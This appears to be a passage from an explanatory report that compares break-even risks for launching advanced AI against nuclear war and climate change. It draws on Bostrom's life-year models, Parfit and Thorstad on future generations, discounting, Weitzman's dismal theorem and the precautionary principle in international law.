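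These results support spending money on safety, and they are compatible with either building AI or refusing to build it. A society might find that no amount of spending it can afford brings the risk below the most it will accept.

### Bostrom's 97%

Bostrom leaves money aside at first and counts years of life. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence would cure diseases and reverse ageing, so that everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived. About 0.07% of such people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence now, rather than never, increases expected lifespan if

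(1 − *a*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *a* is the chance that it kills everyone. The break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, it would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The figure is 97% because the life AI could bring is 35 times as long as the life people would risk, and Bostrom counts every year equally. He also considers discounting future years by 3% a year, which reduces the value of the longer life much more than that of the shorter one. The next table adds assumptions one at a time. Its last column gives the best time to launch if the risk today is 50% and safety progress reduces it by 10% a year.

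| Assumptions | Break-even risk, now or never | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 9 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 44% | 11 years |
| The same, and life after launch is twice as good | 72% | 7 years |
| The same, with risk aversion of 0.26 | 61% | 8 years |

The risk aversion in the last row concerns years of life instead of consumption. Most people with 40 years left would refuse a coin flip between living 80 more years and dying at once, which means they value the first 40 years more than the next 40. Bostrom takes his value of 0.26 from studies of how people value length of life. A much higher value would change his answer. Without time discounting, the break-even risk is 93% at 0.26, 83% at 0.5 and 30% at 0.9. At 1 or above, this type of formula treats immediate death as infinitely bad and rules out any risk of it.

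Jones's and Bostrom's models are closer than the gap between Jones's limits and 97% suggests. If AI in Jones's second model lowered mortality to the level Bostrom expects, the break-even risk at gamma 2 would be about 50%, near Bostrom's own 44% with discounting.

### Ordinary death as the cost of waiting

When launching later is an option, Bostrom's model works much like Binder's, except that waiting does harm because people die of ordinary causes in the meantime. He assumes people have 40 years left on average, so he sets the death rate at a constant 2.5% a year. The table shows how long it is best to wait when all years count equally.

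| Safety progress per year | Launch once the risk falls to | Wait if risk today is 10% | Wait if risk today is 50% | Wait if risk today is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 1.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

With a 10% risk today and safety progress of 10% a year, the best choice in Bostrom's model is to launch advanced AI immediately. With the same inputs, the best choice in Binder's model is to wait 62 years if nuclear war and climate change are the only background hazards. The results differ because Bostrom's model includes deaths from old age during the wait, while Binder's includes only threats to humanity as a whole.

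The constant 2.5% death rate overstates the harm from a short delay. The 170,000 deaths a day mentioned earlier amount to about 0.76% of the world's population a year, because most people alive today are fairly young and have decades to live. Using 0.76% lowers the launch threshold at 10% safety progress from 19% to about 6%. Someone facing a 10% risk should then wait almost five years instead of launching immediately. The death rate of people now alive would rise as they aged, so this correction matters less for long delays.

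Different people should therefore want different launch dates. Again assuming 10% safety progress, someone with eight years left would launch once the risk fell to 54%, while someone with 60 years left would wait until it fell to 13%. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or in bad health have less to lose, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would mean an earlier launch.

In his more elaborate models, the rate of safety progress varies. He expects researchers to learn fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because they can then study it directly, and more slowly once they have solved the easier problems. In many of these cases the best course is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. Test results during the pause could shorten or lengthen it, provided that whoever is in charge would actually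 delay deployment after a bad result.

### Objections to counting life-years

Critics have objected most strongly to the person-affecting starting point. In the basic model, if everyone alive could enjoy a long and happy life, it would not matter whether anyone came after them. They say this assumption nearly guarantees the conclusion, because an immortality that only AI can provide will justify almost any risk.

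Bostrom replies that he treats the person-affecting view as only one part of a more complex ethical position, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. He also argues that governments spend far more on present citizens than on distant generations. His critics answer that caring less about the future is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Their argument is stronger, because a government that spends little on people who will live in 2200 may still want humanity to survive until then. But Bostrom's defence of studying one view at a time is reasonable, as long as nobody presents the 97% figure as a conclusion about what humanity should do.

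The calculation may also misrepresent what the people it does count want. Many parents care more about their children's lives than about their own, and some people don't want to live for centuries in a world they would no longer understand. Bostrom answers that concern for family can favor either delay or speed, since grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people might want an earlier launch to save their parents. His answer is fair for relatives who are already alive, but it doesn't address the wish to have descendants.

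He also considers the view that a life of about 70 years is complete and further years add little. If so, the best launch date would be significantly later, because the young would still risk losing a great deal while everyone would gain less from living longer. He thinks this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. One study asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of their next year they would trade for excellent health, and over two-thirds would part with no more than a month.

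**Outcomes worse than death** are missing from the basic calculation, which counts a failed launch as zero. A system that obeyed a small group of cruel people could keep others alive in misery. If one failure in ten led to 1,400 years of life as bad as the successful outcome is good, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 88%. If half of all failures did, it would fall to 65%. Bostrom also notes that misaligned AI might leave some or all people alive, which would raise the break-even risk.

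**Other routes to longer life** are perhaps the most practical objection. The whole gain from 40 years of remaining life to 1,400 is attributed to superintelligence, although specialised AI or ordinary medical research might deliver part of it. If such research raised remaining life expectancy to 400 years, the best delay before launch would rise from nothing to 17 years, assuming a 10% AI risk and safety progress of 10% a year. Bostrom agrees that progress against ageing would justify a longer delay, and models a sharp fall in mortality before launch. He notes that research on ageing has been slow, and that new treatments need long trials before they reach most of the world. Nobody knows whether they would arrive in time for people who are now old, but that uncertainty is a reason to fund the research whatever one thinks about AI.

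### How little nuclear war matters in these models

The superforecasters gave a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100. If such a catastrophe killed 10% of humanity, the expected loss would be 0.4% of the population over 78 years, which adds about 0.005 percentage points to yearly mortality. Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% is about 500 times as high, and the actual rate of 0.76% is about 150 times as high.

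In Bostrom's basic model, removing the danger of nuclear war would add about a month to the average remaining life of 40 years. If superintelligence only ended nuclear war, it would justify an AI risk of about 0.2%. In Jones's second model, the figure is 0.26% when gamma is 2. Nearly all of the support for taking large risks in these models comes from medicine.

The figure of 0.005 points is a lower bound for several reasons. Ten per cent is the smallest death toll that the forecast counts as a catastrophe, and the worst famine estimates are around eight times as high. The forecast also excludes wars that kill fewer people. Survivors of a large war might live shorter lives, and they might miss the medical advances that Bostrom expects if the war wrecked the world's laboratories and chip factories.

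| Effect of a nuclear catastrophe | Added yearly mortality | Bostrom's death rate is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Kills 10% of humanity | 0.005 points | 490 |
| Kills half of humanity | 0.026 points | 100 |
| Kills 80% of humanity | 0.041 points | 60 |
| Kills everyone, or costs every survivor as much as death would | 0.051 points | 50 |

The toll can therefore change the result by at most a factor of ten. A larger change requires a higher probability of war. Jackson Wagner guessed that someone like him has a 0.2% to 0.5% chance each year of being killed in a nuclear war. That would be 8% to 20% of Bostrom's death rate, enough to matter a good deal to someone who lives near a likely target.

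Deaths from climate change would have a similarly small effect. If warming killed a million people every year, it would add about 0.012 percentage points to the yearly death rate, roughly 1/200 of Bostrom's rate.

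## How do future generations change the comparison?

The lifespan models in the previous section treat extinction as the death of everyone now alive. An impersonal view also counts every future life that extinction would prevent. On that view, a danger that could end humanity is much worse than one that would leave survivors, and the losses from a delay look much smaller.

### Parfit's three outcomes

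In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believes most people see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. He thinks the difference between the two wars is "very much greater".

Derek Parfit argued that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the first war. He would be wrong if only the deaths mattered, because with today's population the first war would kill about 8.1 billion people and the second only another 82 million. But the second war would also prevent all future generations. The Earth will stay habitable for at least a billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible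 history lasted a day, everything so far would have taken less than a second.

Parfit gives two reasons to care about the loss of future generations. Classical utilitarians would regret the happiness that future people never got to have. Others see little value in a mere sum of happiness but care about science, art and progress towards a just world, and the greatest achievements in these may be far in the future.

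Some people reject both reasons. Antinatalists believe extinction would be better than survival even if future people were happy (Roberts 2025, *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*). Less extreme opinions shift easily. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long term, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

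### How the ranking changes

Parfit was writing about nuclear war, but his argument now tends to shift concern from nuclear war to AI, because forecasters expect a nuclear war to leave survivors and are less sure that an AI catastrophe would. If extinction is *K* times as bad as a catastrophe from which humanity recovers, the superforecasters' medians imply an expected loss by 2100 proportional to 3.93 + 0.074*K* for nuclear weapons and 1.75 + 0.38*K* for AI.

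| How many times worse extinction is (*K*) | Expected loss from AI, divided by that from nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 |
| No limit | 5.1 |

AI and nuclear weapons are equally important risks when *K* is about 7. Someone who counts only deaths, and expects a typical catastrophe to kill a tenth of humanity, would use a *K* of 10 and already rank AI slightly higher. If they expected it to kill half, *K* would be 2 and nuclear weapons would rank higher. Counting future generations ranks AI higher, but on these forecasts it can't make AI more than about five times as important.

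Ord's figures produce a much larger change. Shulman and Thornley report that he puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5% over a century, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1%. If such a war killed five of nine billion people and an AI catastrophe killed everyone, AI's expected death toll would be about 3.5 times as high. If only permanent losses count, AI is 100 times as important.

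Those figures imply that only one full-scale nuclear war in 50 would permanently end humanity's prospects. The philosopher David Thorstad is similarly hopeful in *High Risk, Low Reward*, writing that even after a war that killed 99% of people, civilisation "could, and likely would, be rebuilt". If one war in five prevented recovery instead, AI would be only ten times as important. Shulman and Thornley note that a war could also damage the long-term future without preventing recovery, by changing the kind of societies that shape it.

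Ord gave climate change and nuclear war the same estimate of existential risk, so if only permanent losses count, climate change ranks as far below AI as nuclear war does, unless the indirect effects described earlier are large.

### Bostrom's case for patience

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins by estimating how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement, which seems to favor moving quickly. Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run conscious minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

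However, a delay loses only a tiny fraction of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts *T* years and each year is equally valuable, a delay of *Y* years loses *Y*/*T* of its value. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point gains about a hundredth of that value, so it is worth a delay of *T*/100 years. For a future of a billion years, that is the 10 million years in Bostrom's paper.

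This reverses the conclusion that follows from counting only people now alive. Waiting a year for a much longer life takes up a fortieth of the time left to a person with 40 years to live, but only a billionth of a billion-year future. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that someone who counts all possible lives should always choose safety over speed, while someone who counts only existing people has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that they die of old age first.

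On the impersonal view, delay is harmful mainly because of the background hazard. Ord puts the yearly risk from nuclear war and climate change at 0.002%, which is 20,000 times the one-billionth loss that a year's delay would otherwise cause. The best wait is therefore almost exactly Binder's 62 years. With the same 10% AI risk and 10% yearly safety progress but no background hazard, it would be about 160 years. Nuclear war and climate change are a strong reason not to wait longer on this view, unlike in the lifespan models.

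Bostrom's argument supports delaying advanced AI much better than never building it. If only advanced AI could take people to other stars, never building it would leave humanity with about one ten-trillionth of the population he considers possible. Building it immediately would then be better than never building it, even at a 99.99% risk of extinction. Few people would accept that gamble, but it follows from the same method of adding up possible lives that produces the 10-million-year figure.

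### A future cut short by other dangers

In *High risk, low reward*, the full paper behind his shorter article, Thorstad argues that a high risk of extinction makes preventing it this century less valuable than Bostrom's argument suggests. Suppose each century of human life is worth the same amount, *v*, and humanity faces a risk *r* of extinction in every century. The expected value of the future is then

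*v*(1 − *r*) / *r*.

If the risk is 20% in every century, the future is worth four centuries of human life, compared with 999 if the risk is 0.1%. If *r* is the risk per century, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *fr*. Survival is worth *v*/*r*, including the present century, where *v* is the value of one century. The benefit is therefore *fv*, which doesn't depend on *r*. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk started at 20% or 2%.

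If later centuries are more valuable than this one, that adds much to the value of reducing existential risk only when the risk per century is low. If a century's value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century when the risk is 20%, but almost 50,000 times when it is 0.2%. If the risk were 20% and values did not grow, even cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of the present century's value.

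Anyone who thinks the danger is high today and preventing extinction is overwhelmingly important therefore needs the danger to end fairly soon. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. The table gives the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, if the risk stays at 20% per century during the dangerous period and then drops. (One sentence in the paper gives 160 for the case that should be 16.)

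| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, the person should spend heavily on surviving. If it lasts a year, survival is almost impossible, and the person should make the remaining days as good as possible.

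He finds the usual reasons for expecting the danger to end too weak:

- **Wisdom.** If countries learned to act as one, they would care about more people. But some already contain over 5% of the world's population, so unity could make reducing the risk at most about 20 times as important to them.
- **Wealth.** He doubts the Kuznets curve discussed earlier, because he thinks new technology causes most of the danger, not consumption, and governments may spend less on safety than they should.
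- **Space settlement.** Colonies on other planets would protect against asteroids, but engineered diseases and hostile AI could probably reach them.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that even if the risk is constant, it might be much lower than 0.1% a year. It cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks that figure is at least ten times too high. Humanity would survive about 1,000 years on average at a yearly risk of 0.1%, and 10,000 at 0.01%. Someone who finds the two equally credible should expect 5,500 years, the same as if the risk were constant at about 0.018% a year.

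Uncertainty about the time of perils has a similar effect. Suppose the risk is 20% per century, with a 1% chance that it falls to 0.01% after two centuries and a 99% chance that it never falls. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 1.7 centuries, compared with 0.1 if the risk were certain to stay at 20%. Thorstad's model is a good objection to assuming a safe future, but it makes the far future unimportant only if someone is very confident that the danger will continue.

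It also reduces the stakes without changing the ranking. At 20% per century, extinction now would eliminate five centuries of expected value. If a recoverable catastrophe destroyed a tenth of a century of value, *K* would be 50, and AI would still be 2.7 times as important as nuclear weapons on the superforecasters' figures.

### Would AI end the danger?

Thorstad's paper sets aside the possibility that AI might make the future safer by managing all the other risks. An earlier essay, *Existential risk pessimism* (Thorstad, 2022), suggests that the arguments for a time of perils that don't appeal to AI are not strong enough, which makes this omission important. Commenting on Harris's (2023) summary of the paper, a reader called Larks objects that AI is the main reason most people believe the danger will end.

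titotal replies there that AI could reduce other risks, but that expecting it to bring them almost to zero forever seems like wishful thinking. If AI permanently halved a risk of 20% per century, the future would be worth nine centuries instead of four, which is a large gain but not an astronomical one. Wei Dai, another reader, asks what could keep killing civilisations at a rate of 10% per century once technology had stopped producing surprises and people had built defences against every known threat. He puts the chance that such an unstoppable threat exists at perhaps 20%.

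This disagreement strongly affects the break-even risk. The next table compares building AI now with never building it, assuming the risk without AI stays at 20% per century.

| Risk per century after a successful launch | Value of the future, in centuries | Break-even AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0% |
| 10% | 9 | 56% |
| 5% | 19 | 79% |
| 1% | 99 | 96% |

The example at the start of this report counted only one century, and cutting the other hazards to 5% justified an AI risk of at most 15.8%. Counting every later century raises that limit to 79%. But the 79% limit assumes that the danger never falls without AI. If it would fall to 0.1% per century after two centuries without AI, an AI that lowered it to 0.1% immediately would justify a risk of at most 36%.

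The belief that AI will end the danger is therefore a reason to build it eventually, but with great care. If the belief is right, never launching AI would be a very large loss, and a failed launch would be a much greater loss than it would otherwise be.

### Harms that arrive at different dates

Economists usually give future harms less weight through a discount rate. Nicholas Stern, in his 2006 review of climate change for the British government, used a rate of about 1.4% a year. The American economist William Nordhaus used about 5.5% and recommended a more gradual response. Both calculated the rate as

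pure time preference + risk aversion × economic growth.

Pure time preference means giving a harm less weight simply because it comes later. Stern set it at 0.1% a year, to allow only for the chance that humanity dies out, and Nordhaus set it at 1.5%. The rest of the discount rate reflects the expectation that later generations will be richer, so losing a dollar will hurt them less.

The table shows today's value of $100 of damage at three discount rates, assuming that AI does its damage in 20 years, that nuclear war is equally likely in every year of the next century, and that climate damage comes in 100 or 300 years.

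| Discount rate | AI, in 20 years | Nuclear war, any time this century | Climate, in 100 years | Climate, in 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $98 | $95 | $90 | $74 |
| 1.4% | $76 | $54 | $25 | $1.50 |
| 5.5% | $34 | $19 | 47 cents | A thousandth of a cent |

The AI damage counts three times as much as equal climate damage a century from now at Stern's discount rate, and 72 times as much at Nordhaus's. Much of the apparent difference between AI and climate change can therefore come from the discount rate, even if the two would do equal harm.

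A high rate of pure time preference weakens Parfit's reason for putting AI first, because it shrinks the value of later generations. If each year of human life is equally valuable before discounting, an endless future is worth about 1,000 undiscounted years at a rate of 0.1% and about 67 at 1.5%. A one-percentage-point cut in extinction risk then justifies a delay of about ten years at the lower rate and eight months at the higher one, instead of 10 million years.

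These last figures leave out the growth part of the rate, since lives don't become less valuable because other people grow richer. Including it would also be odd for catastrophes, whose survivors might be much poorer than people today. Many philosophers also reject pure time preference, because they see no reason why people's dates of birth should change how much they matter. But Thorstad points out that the risk of extinction can have some of the same effect as pure time preference. A risk of 20% per century is about 0.22% a year, more than twice Stern's figure.

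### Spending without counting future people

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments don't need to settle any of this before they spend more on preventing catastrophes, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more than the United States does now. A policy based on the overwhelming importance of future generations could demand extreme sacrifices, such as cuts to pensions and medical care to pay for underground refuges, and voters would reject it.

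A global catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Combining Ord's figures for AI, engineered pandemics and full-scale nuclear war gives a 17% chance of such an event within a century, or about 1.85% per decade. An American's chance of dying in one this decade would then be about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Their proposed programme would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. It includes better vaccines and protective equipment, monitoring of waste water for new diseases, taking US missiles off high alert, keeping AI out of nuclear command, and research on AI safety. They assume it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points:

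1. At least five-ninths of people would die in such a catastrophe, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 expected lives.
3. At $7 million a life, the low end of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

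The benefits are over 20 times the costs under assumptions they consider more reasonable: a 0.5-point reduction in risk, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate.

The 0.1-point reduction is their judgement, and they do not fully defend it. Under their cautious assumptions, the programme pays for itself if the reduction is at least 0.062 points. If the programme prevented catastrophes that killed only a tenth of humanity, the benefit under those assumptions would fall to about $116 billion, well below the cost. Under their more favourable assumptions, it would still be about $1.4 trillion.

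Counting future people would change how governments divide funding among these risks. A full-scale nuclear war is much more likely than one that permanently ends humanity's prospects, so preventing it does more for people now alive than for the far future. Shulman and Thornley expect that a government focused on future generations would move some funding from nuclear war to AI and pandemics. They think this would reduce existential risk only slightly further, because the best measures against AI and pandemics would already be funded. Their analysis supports spending on safety whether or not anyone builds advanced AI, but it does not establish how long a government should wait.

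### Could a world run by AI have value?

Human extinction might not end everything of value if AI systems survived. Almost all the potential lives in Bostrom's larger estimate are minds running on computers, so anyone who accepts it already believes that such minds can matter. His 2013 definition of existential catastrophe also refers to intelligent life originating on Earth, which could include AI.

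On Parfit's first reason, AI successors would need to have experiences and good lives, however intelligent they were. On his second, it might matter more that they continued science and art or built a just society, though a brilliant theorem may be worth less if nobody enjoys understanding it. Someone who values humanity's own families, cultures and unfinished projects would still count most of the future as lost.

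A system that killed everyone to gain resources would have no particular reason to create happy minds. It might fill the world with machinery that feels nothing, or with minds that suffer. If the resulting world is worth a fraction *w* of the human future, averaged over the possible outcomes, then extinction caused by AI loses 1 − *w* of that future's value. For example, a 20% chance of a world as valuable as the human future and an 80% chance of one worth nothing gives a *w* of 0.2, which reduces the loss by a fifth. If suffering made *w* negative, the loss would exceed the value of the whole human future.

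AI's long-term importance would fall to that of nuclear war only if *w* were about 0.8 on the superforecasters' figures, or 0.99 on Ord's. Justifying either value would require great confidence about minds that do not yet exist, and even then the deaths of everyone alive would count in full.

A valuable successor also modestly strengthens the case for launching AI earlier. In Binder's model, a *w* of 0.5 roughly doubles the transition risk worth accepting, which shortens the 62-year wait by about seven years.

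## How should one decide when the probabilities are so uncertain?

A break-even calculation needs probabilities, and the published ones for AI, nuclear war and climate change are based largely on judgement. Economists faced the same problem in climate policy and disagreed about whether ordinary cost-benefit analysis would work. Others have looked for rules that don't need exact probabilities, such as guarding against the worst case or keeping the choice open until people know more.

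### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that the least likely outcomes can overwhelm everything else in a cost-benefit analysis. He called this result the "dismal theorem". It concerns the tail of a probability distribution, which contains the rare outcomes far from the average. His reasoning has four steps:

1. People have to estimate how widely outcomes vary from a limited number of observations.
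2. Those observations say a lot about ordinary outcomes and very little about extremes. The true spread may be wider than it looks, so an honest estimate makes extremes more likely than a normal bell curve would.
3. Each further loss hurts more as people get poorer. With a risk aversion of 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen by nine-tenths.
4. If the harm grows faster than the probability shrinks, the expected loss keeps rising as the analyst includes worse cases, and never settles on a figure.

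Suppose that every tenfold fall in consumption makes an extra dollar 100 times as valuable. If each further tenfold fall is 1,000 times less likely than the one before, it adds a tenth as much to the expected value of a dollar saved for the future, and the total is finite. If it is only ten times less likely, it adds ten times as much, and the total grows without limit. In Weitzman's own version, the probabilities shrink even more slowly.

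Climate sensitivity, the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, has a long tail partly because of feedbacks. If *g* measures their strength, the sensitivity is roughly 1.2 / (1 − *g*) degrees. This is 3°C when *g* is 0.6, 6°C when it is 0.8 and 12°C when it is 0.9, so a small error in *g* can cause a large error in the estimated warming. Including slow feedbacks such as methane from thawing permafrost, Weitzman put the chance of more than 10°C at about 5%, and of more than 20°C at about 1%. He called these estimates "wildly uncertain".

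Taken literally, an infinite expected loss would justify giving up almost everything to avoid it. Weitzman therefore set a minimum level of consumption, based on how much people would pay to survive. Let *q* be the probability of a catastrophe that ends life, and *λ* the value of survival, in multiples of consumption per person. With a risk aversion of 2, his assumptions imply that people would give up a share of their consumption equal to *qλ* / (1 + *qλ*) to remove the risk.

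| Probability of catastrophe | *λ* = 100 | *λ* = 1,000 | *λ* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.5% | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| 10% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

Weitzman took 100 as a rough value for one person's life, and thought the figure for civilisation should be much higher. His own example is the 83% in the middle of the table. The answer is no longer infinite, but it now depends on the figure for civilisation, which nobody knows how to measure.

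### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, whose climate models were among those Weitzman criticized, replied the same year in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters, but found that the theorem holds only under limited conditions.

One assumption in Weitzman's formula is that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, imagines an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. Under the formula, they should pay even if the chance of an impact were one in 10 to the power of a million. Societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive, so Nordhaus would treat a catastrophe as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

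The theorem also requires a fat enough tail. Nordhaus looked at economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Severe ones were fairly common, with output falling by more than half in about 1.1% of country-years. But the frequency of collapses fell so quickly with their severity that the theorem would apply only to a society with a risk aversion of at least 4, twice Weitzman's figure. He also used 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue that climate sensitivity is very unlikely to exceed about 12°C.

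The ice cores are better evidence than the collapses. People in a ruined country can import food or leave, and neither would be possible if the whole world collapsed.

Nordhaus's most useful objection is that the theorem doesn't include policies. The choice between policies should depend on how much each one changes the tail. If nobody could stop the largest asteroids, they would have no bearing on which asteroid defence to build, however terrible they were. Nordhaus gives the example of a building code that keeps houses 100 metres from an earthquake fault. Planners can keep that distance if allowing for rarer earthquakes barely changes it, but no distance is enough if the right one keeps growing to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000.

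Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered that Nordhaus used the same type of utility formula in his own models. If it gives absurd results in extreme cases, Nordhaus's advice to cut emissions gradually also depends on an arbitrary choice. Nordhaus is right that nobody should act on an infinite loss, but the table supports Weitzman's less dramatic point that a finite answer can vary enormously with an assumption the data cannot test.

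### When benefits have a long tail too

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" and nuclear proliferation among perhaps half a dozen other possible disasters on the scale of extreme climate change. He felt that none was nearly as critical, though he admitted this might be little more than intuition. He judged the risks by how much people already know about them. Asteroids worried him less because astronomers have good data on their orbits and past impacts. By that test, advanced AI now fits the theorem better than climate change does, because AI has no historical record comparable to the climate data from ice cores.

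But the benefits of AI could be extreme as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 1% chance of a gain of 10 units, a 0.1% chance of a gain of 100, a 0.01% chance of a gain of 1,000, and so on. Each step adds 0.1 to the expected gain. Suppose harms of the same sizes are half as likely, so each step adds 0.05 to the expected loss. If the gains and harms both continue for six steps, the net result is an expected gain of 0.3. If the gains stop after three steps because there is a limit to how much people can benefit from wealth, and the harms continue for nine, the net result is an expected loss of 0.15. If neither ever stops, the expected gain and expected loss are both infinite, and the difference between them is undefined.

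An analyst who extends only one tail can therefore reach almost any conclusion. Growiec and Prettner write that the total risk from AI should be considered even greater than in their analysis. That may be true, but their analysis also leaves out the longer lives that make up most of the benefit in Jones's model.

Extinction would destroy the same human future whether AI or nuclear war caused it. If humanity has a 90% chance of survival if it builds AI and an 80% chance if it doesn't, building AI is the better choice whether that future contains ten billion lives or a billion times as many. Larger stakes are a reason to work harder on both risks, but they don't favour either choice unless AI would also change how good or how long the future is.

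### Precaution and the worst case

The precautionary principle is a rule for acting before the evidence is complete. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, trace its emergence to the 1980s, when governments had begun to see that harm could become permanent while they waited for proof. Under the best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments should not put off affordable action against serious or irreversible damage merely because the science is unsettled.

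A stronger version of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Under the United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature, activities should not proceed if people do not fully understand their possible harms. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that such a strict principle would forbid both regulation and inaction, because either can be dangerous.

Sunstein does accept a narrower "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate. It is related to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. He thinks maximin is usually a poor guide for regulators, since it ignores everything except the worst case. It becomes more reasonable under three conditions:

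- people cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes
- the worst case is far worse than the worst case of the alternative
- avoiding it does not mean giving up very large gains or paying enormous costs.

Advanced AI comes close to meeting the first condition, although some would say that rough probabilities are still probabilities. It fails the third for anyone who expects AI to double lifespans or end poverty. Sunstein himself has warned that a small or unknown chance of a "miracle" can be the mirror image of a worst case.

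The second condition is the hardest to meet. If humanity builds advanced AI, the worst case includes extinction. If it refuses, an engineered pandemic could still cause extinction, as could a nuclear war, though that is much less likely. If it waits, it could die out during the wait or when the AI is launched. Maximin ignores how likely the worst case is, so it treats all three options as equally bad. The possibility that AI could bring about something worse than extinction, such as a cruel regime that lasts forever, may not break the tie, because a regime could use less advanced technology for the same purpose.

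Ranges of probability can sometimes settle a choice that maximin cannot. Suppose people know only that launching AI today carries a risk between 1% and 20%, and that a year of safety work would remove between 1% and 10% of that risk. Waiting a year would then lower the risk from AI by between 0.01 and 2 percentage points. Nuclear war and climate change would add 0.002 points during that year on Ord's figures, so waiting is safer throughout the range. If the background hazard might be as high as Binder's 0.1 points, waiting is safer in some cases and more dangerous in others, and people have to judge which cases are more likely.

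### Does the law require states to act?

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even though experts disagree about how large that risk is. They think the warnings from AI researchers meet the Rio Declaration's threshold of serious or irreversible damage. They also argue that precaution has become a general principle of international law, because it has spread from environmental law to public health and dangerous technology.

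In 2011 an international tribunal on the law of the sea linked precaution to states' duty of due diligence. It held that this duty applies when evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". Finally, Druzin and colleagues turn to the right to life, because human rights courts can hear complaints about it. They conclude that states must regulate AI and cooperate.

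They compare the AI debate to climate negotiations in the early 1990s, when small island states could not safely wait for certainty. "The proof, we fear, will kill us," said Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations. That is a good answer to anyone who demands proof of irreversible harm before acting.

The argument has weak points, some of which Druzin and colleagues acknowledge. Lawyers still dispute whether precaution binds states outside environmental law, and in 2010 the International Court of Justice declined to hold that precaution reverses the burden of proof. The right to life also supports both sides, since UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, has encouraged states to use AI to protect it through better health care.

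John McGinnis, an American legal scholar, takes the opposite view. He argues that AI is certain to bring substantial benefits, but there is no consensus that it threatens humanity's existence. In his view, regulation aimed at that threat would slow progress, so governments should wait until they know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, of a US technology think tank, similarly warn that precaution would hold back economic growth and social progress.

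Druzin and colleagues reply that international law calls for cost-effective measures, which is different from requiring a measure's benefits to exceed its costs. A government that has decided to reduce a risk should do so as cheaply as it can. This does not help it decide how far to reduce the risk when reducing it means losing cures or protection against other disasters.

McGinnis's certainty applies mainly to existing kinds of AI, and a rule against launching superintelligence would leave their benefits largely intact. His advice to regulate later assumes that governments will still be able to. But a duty to regulate could mean testing, emergency shutdown plans or a temporary halt, and Druzin and colleagues do not show that it requires a ban of any particular length.

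### A gambler who stakes everything

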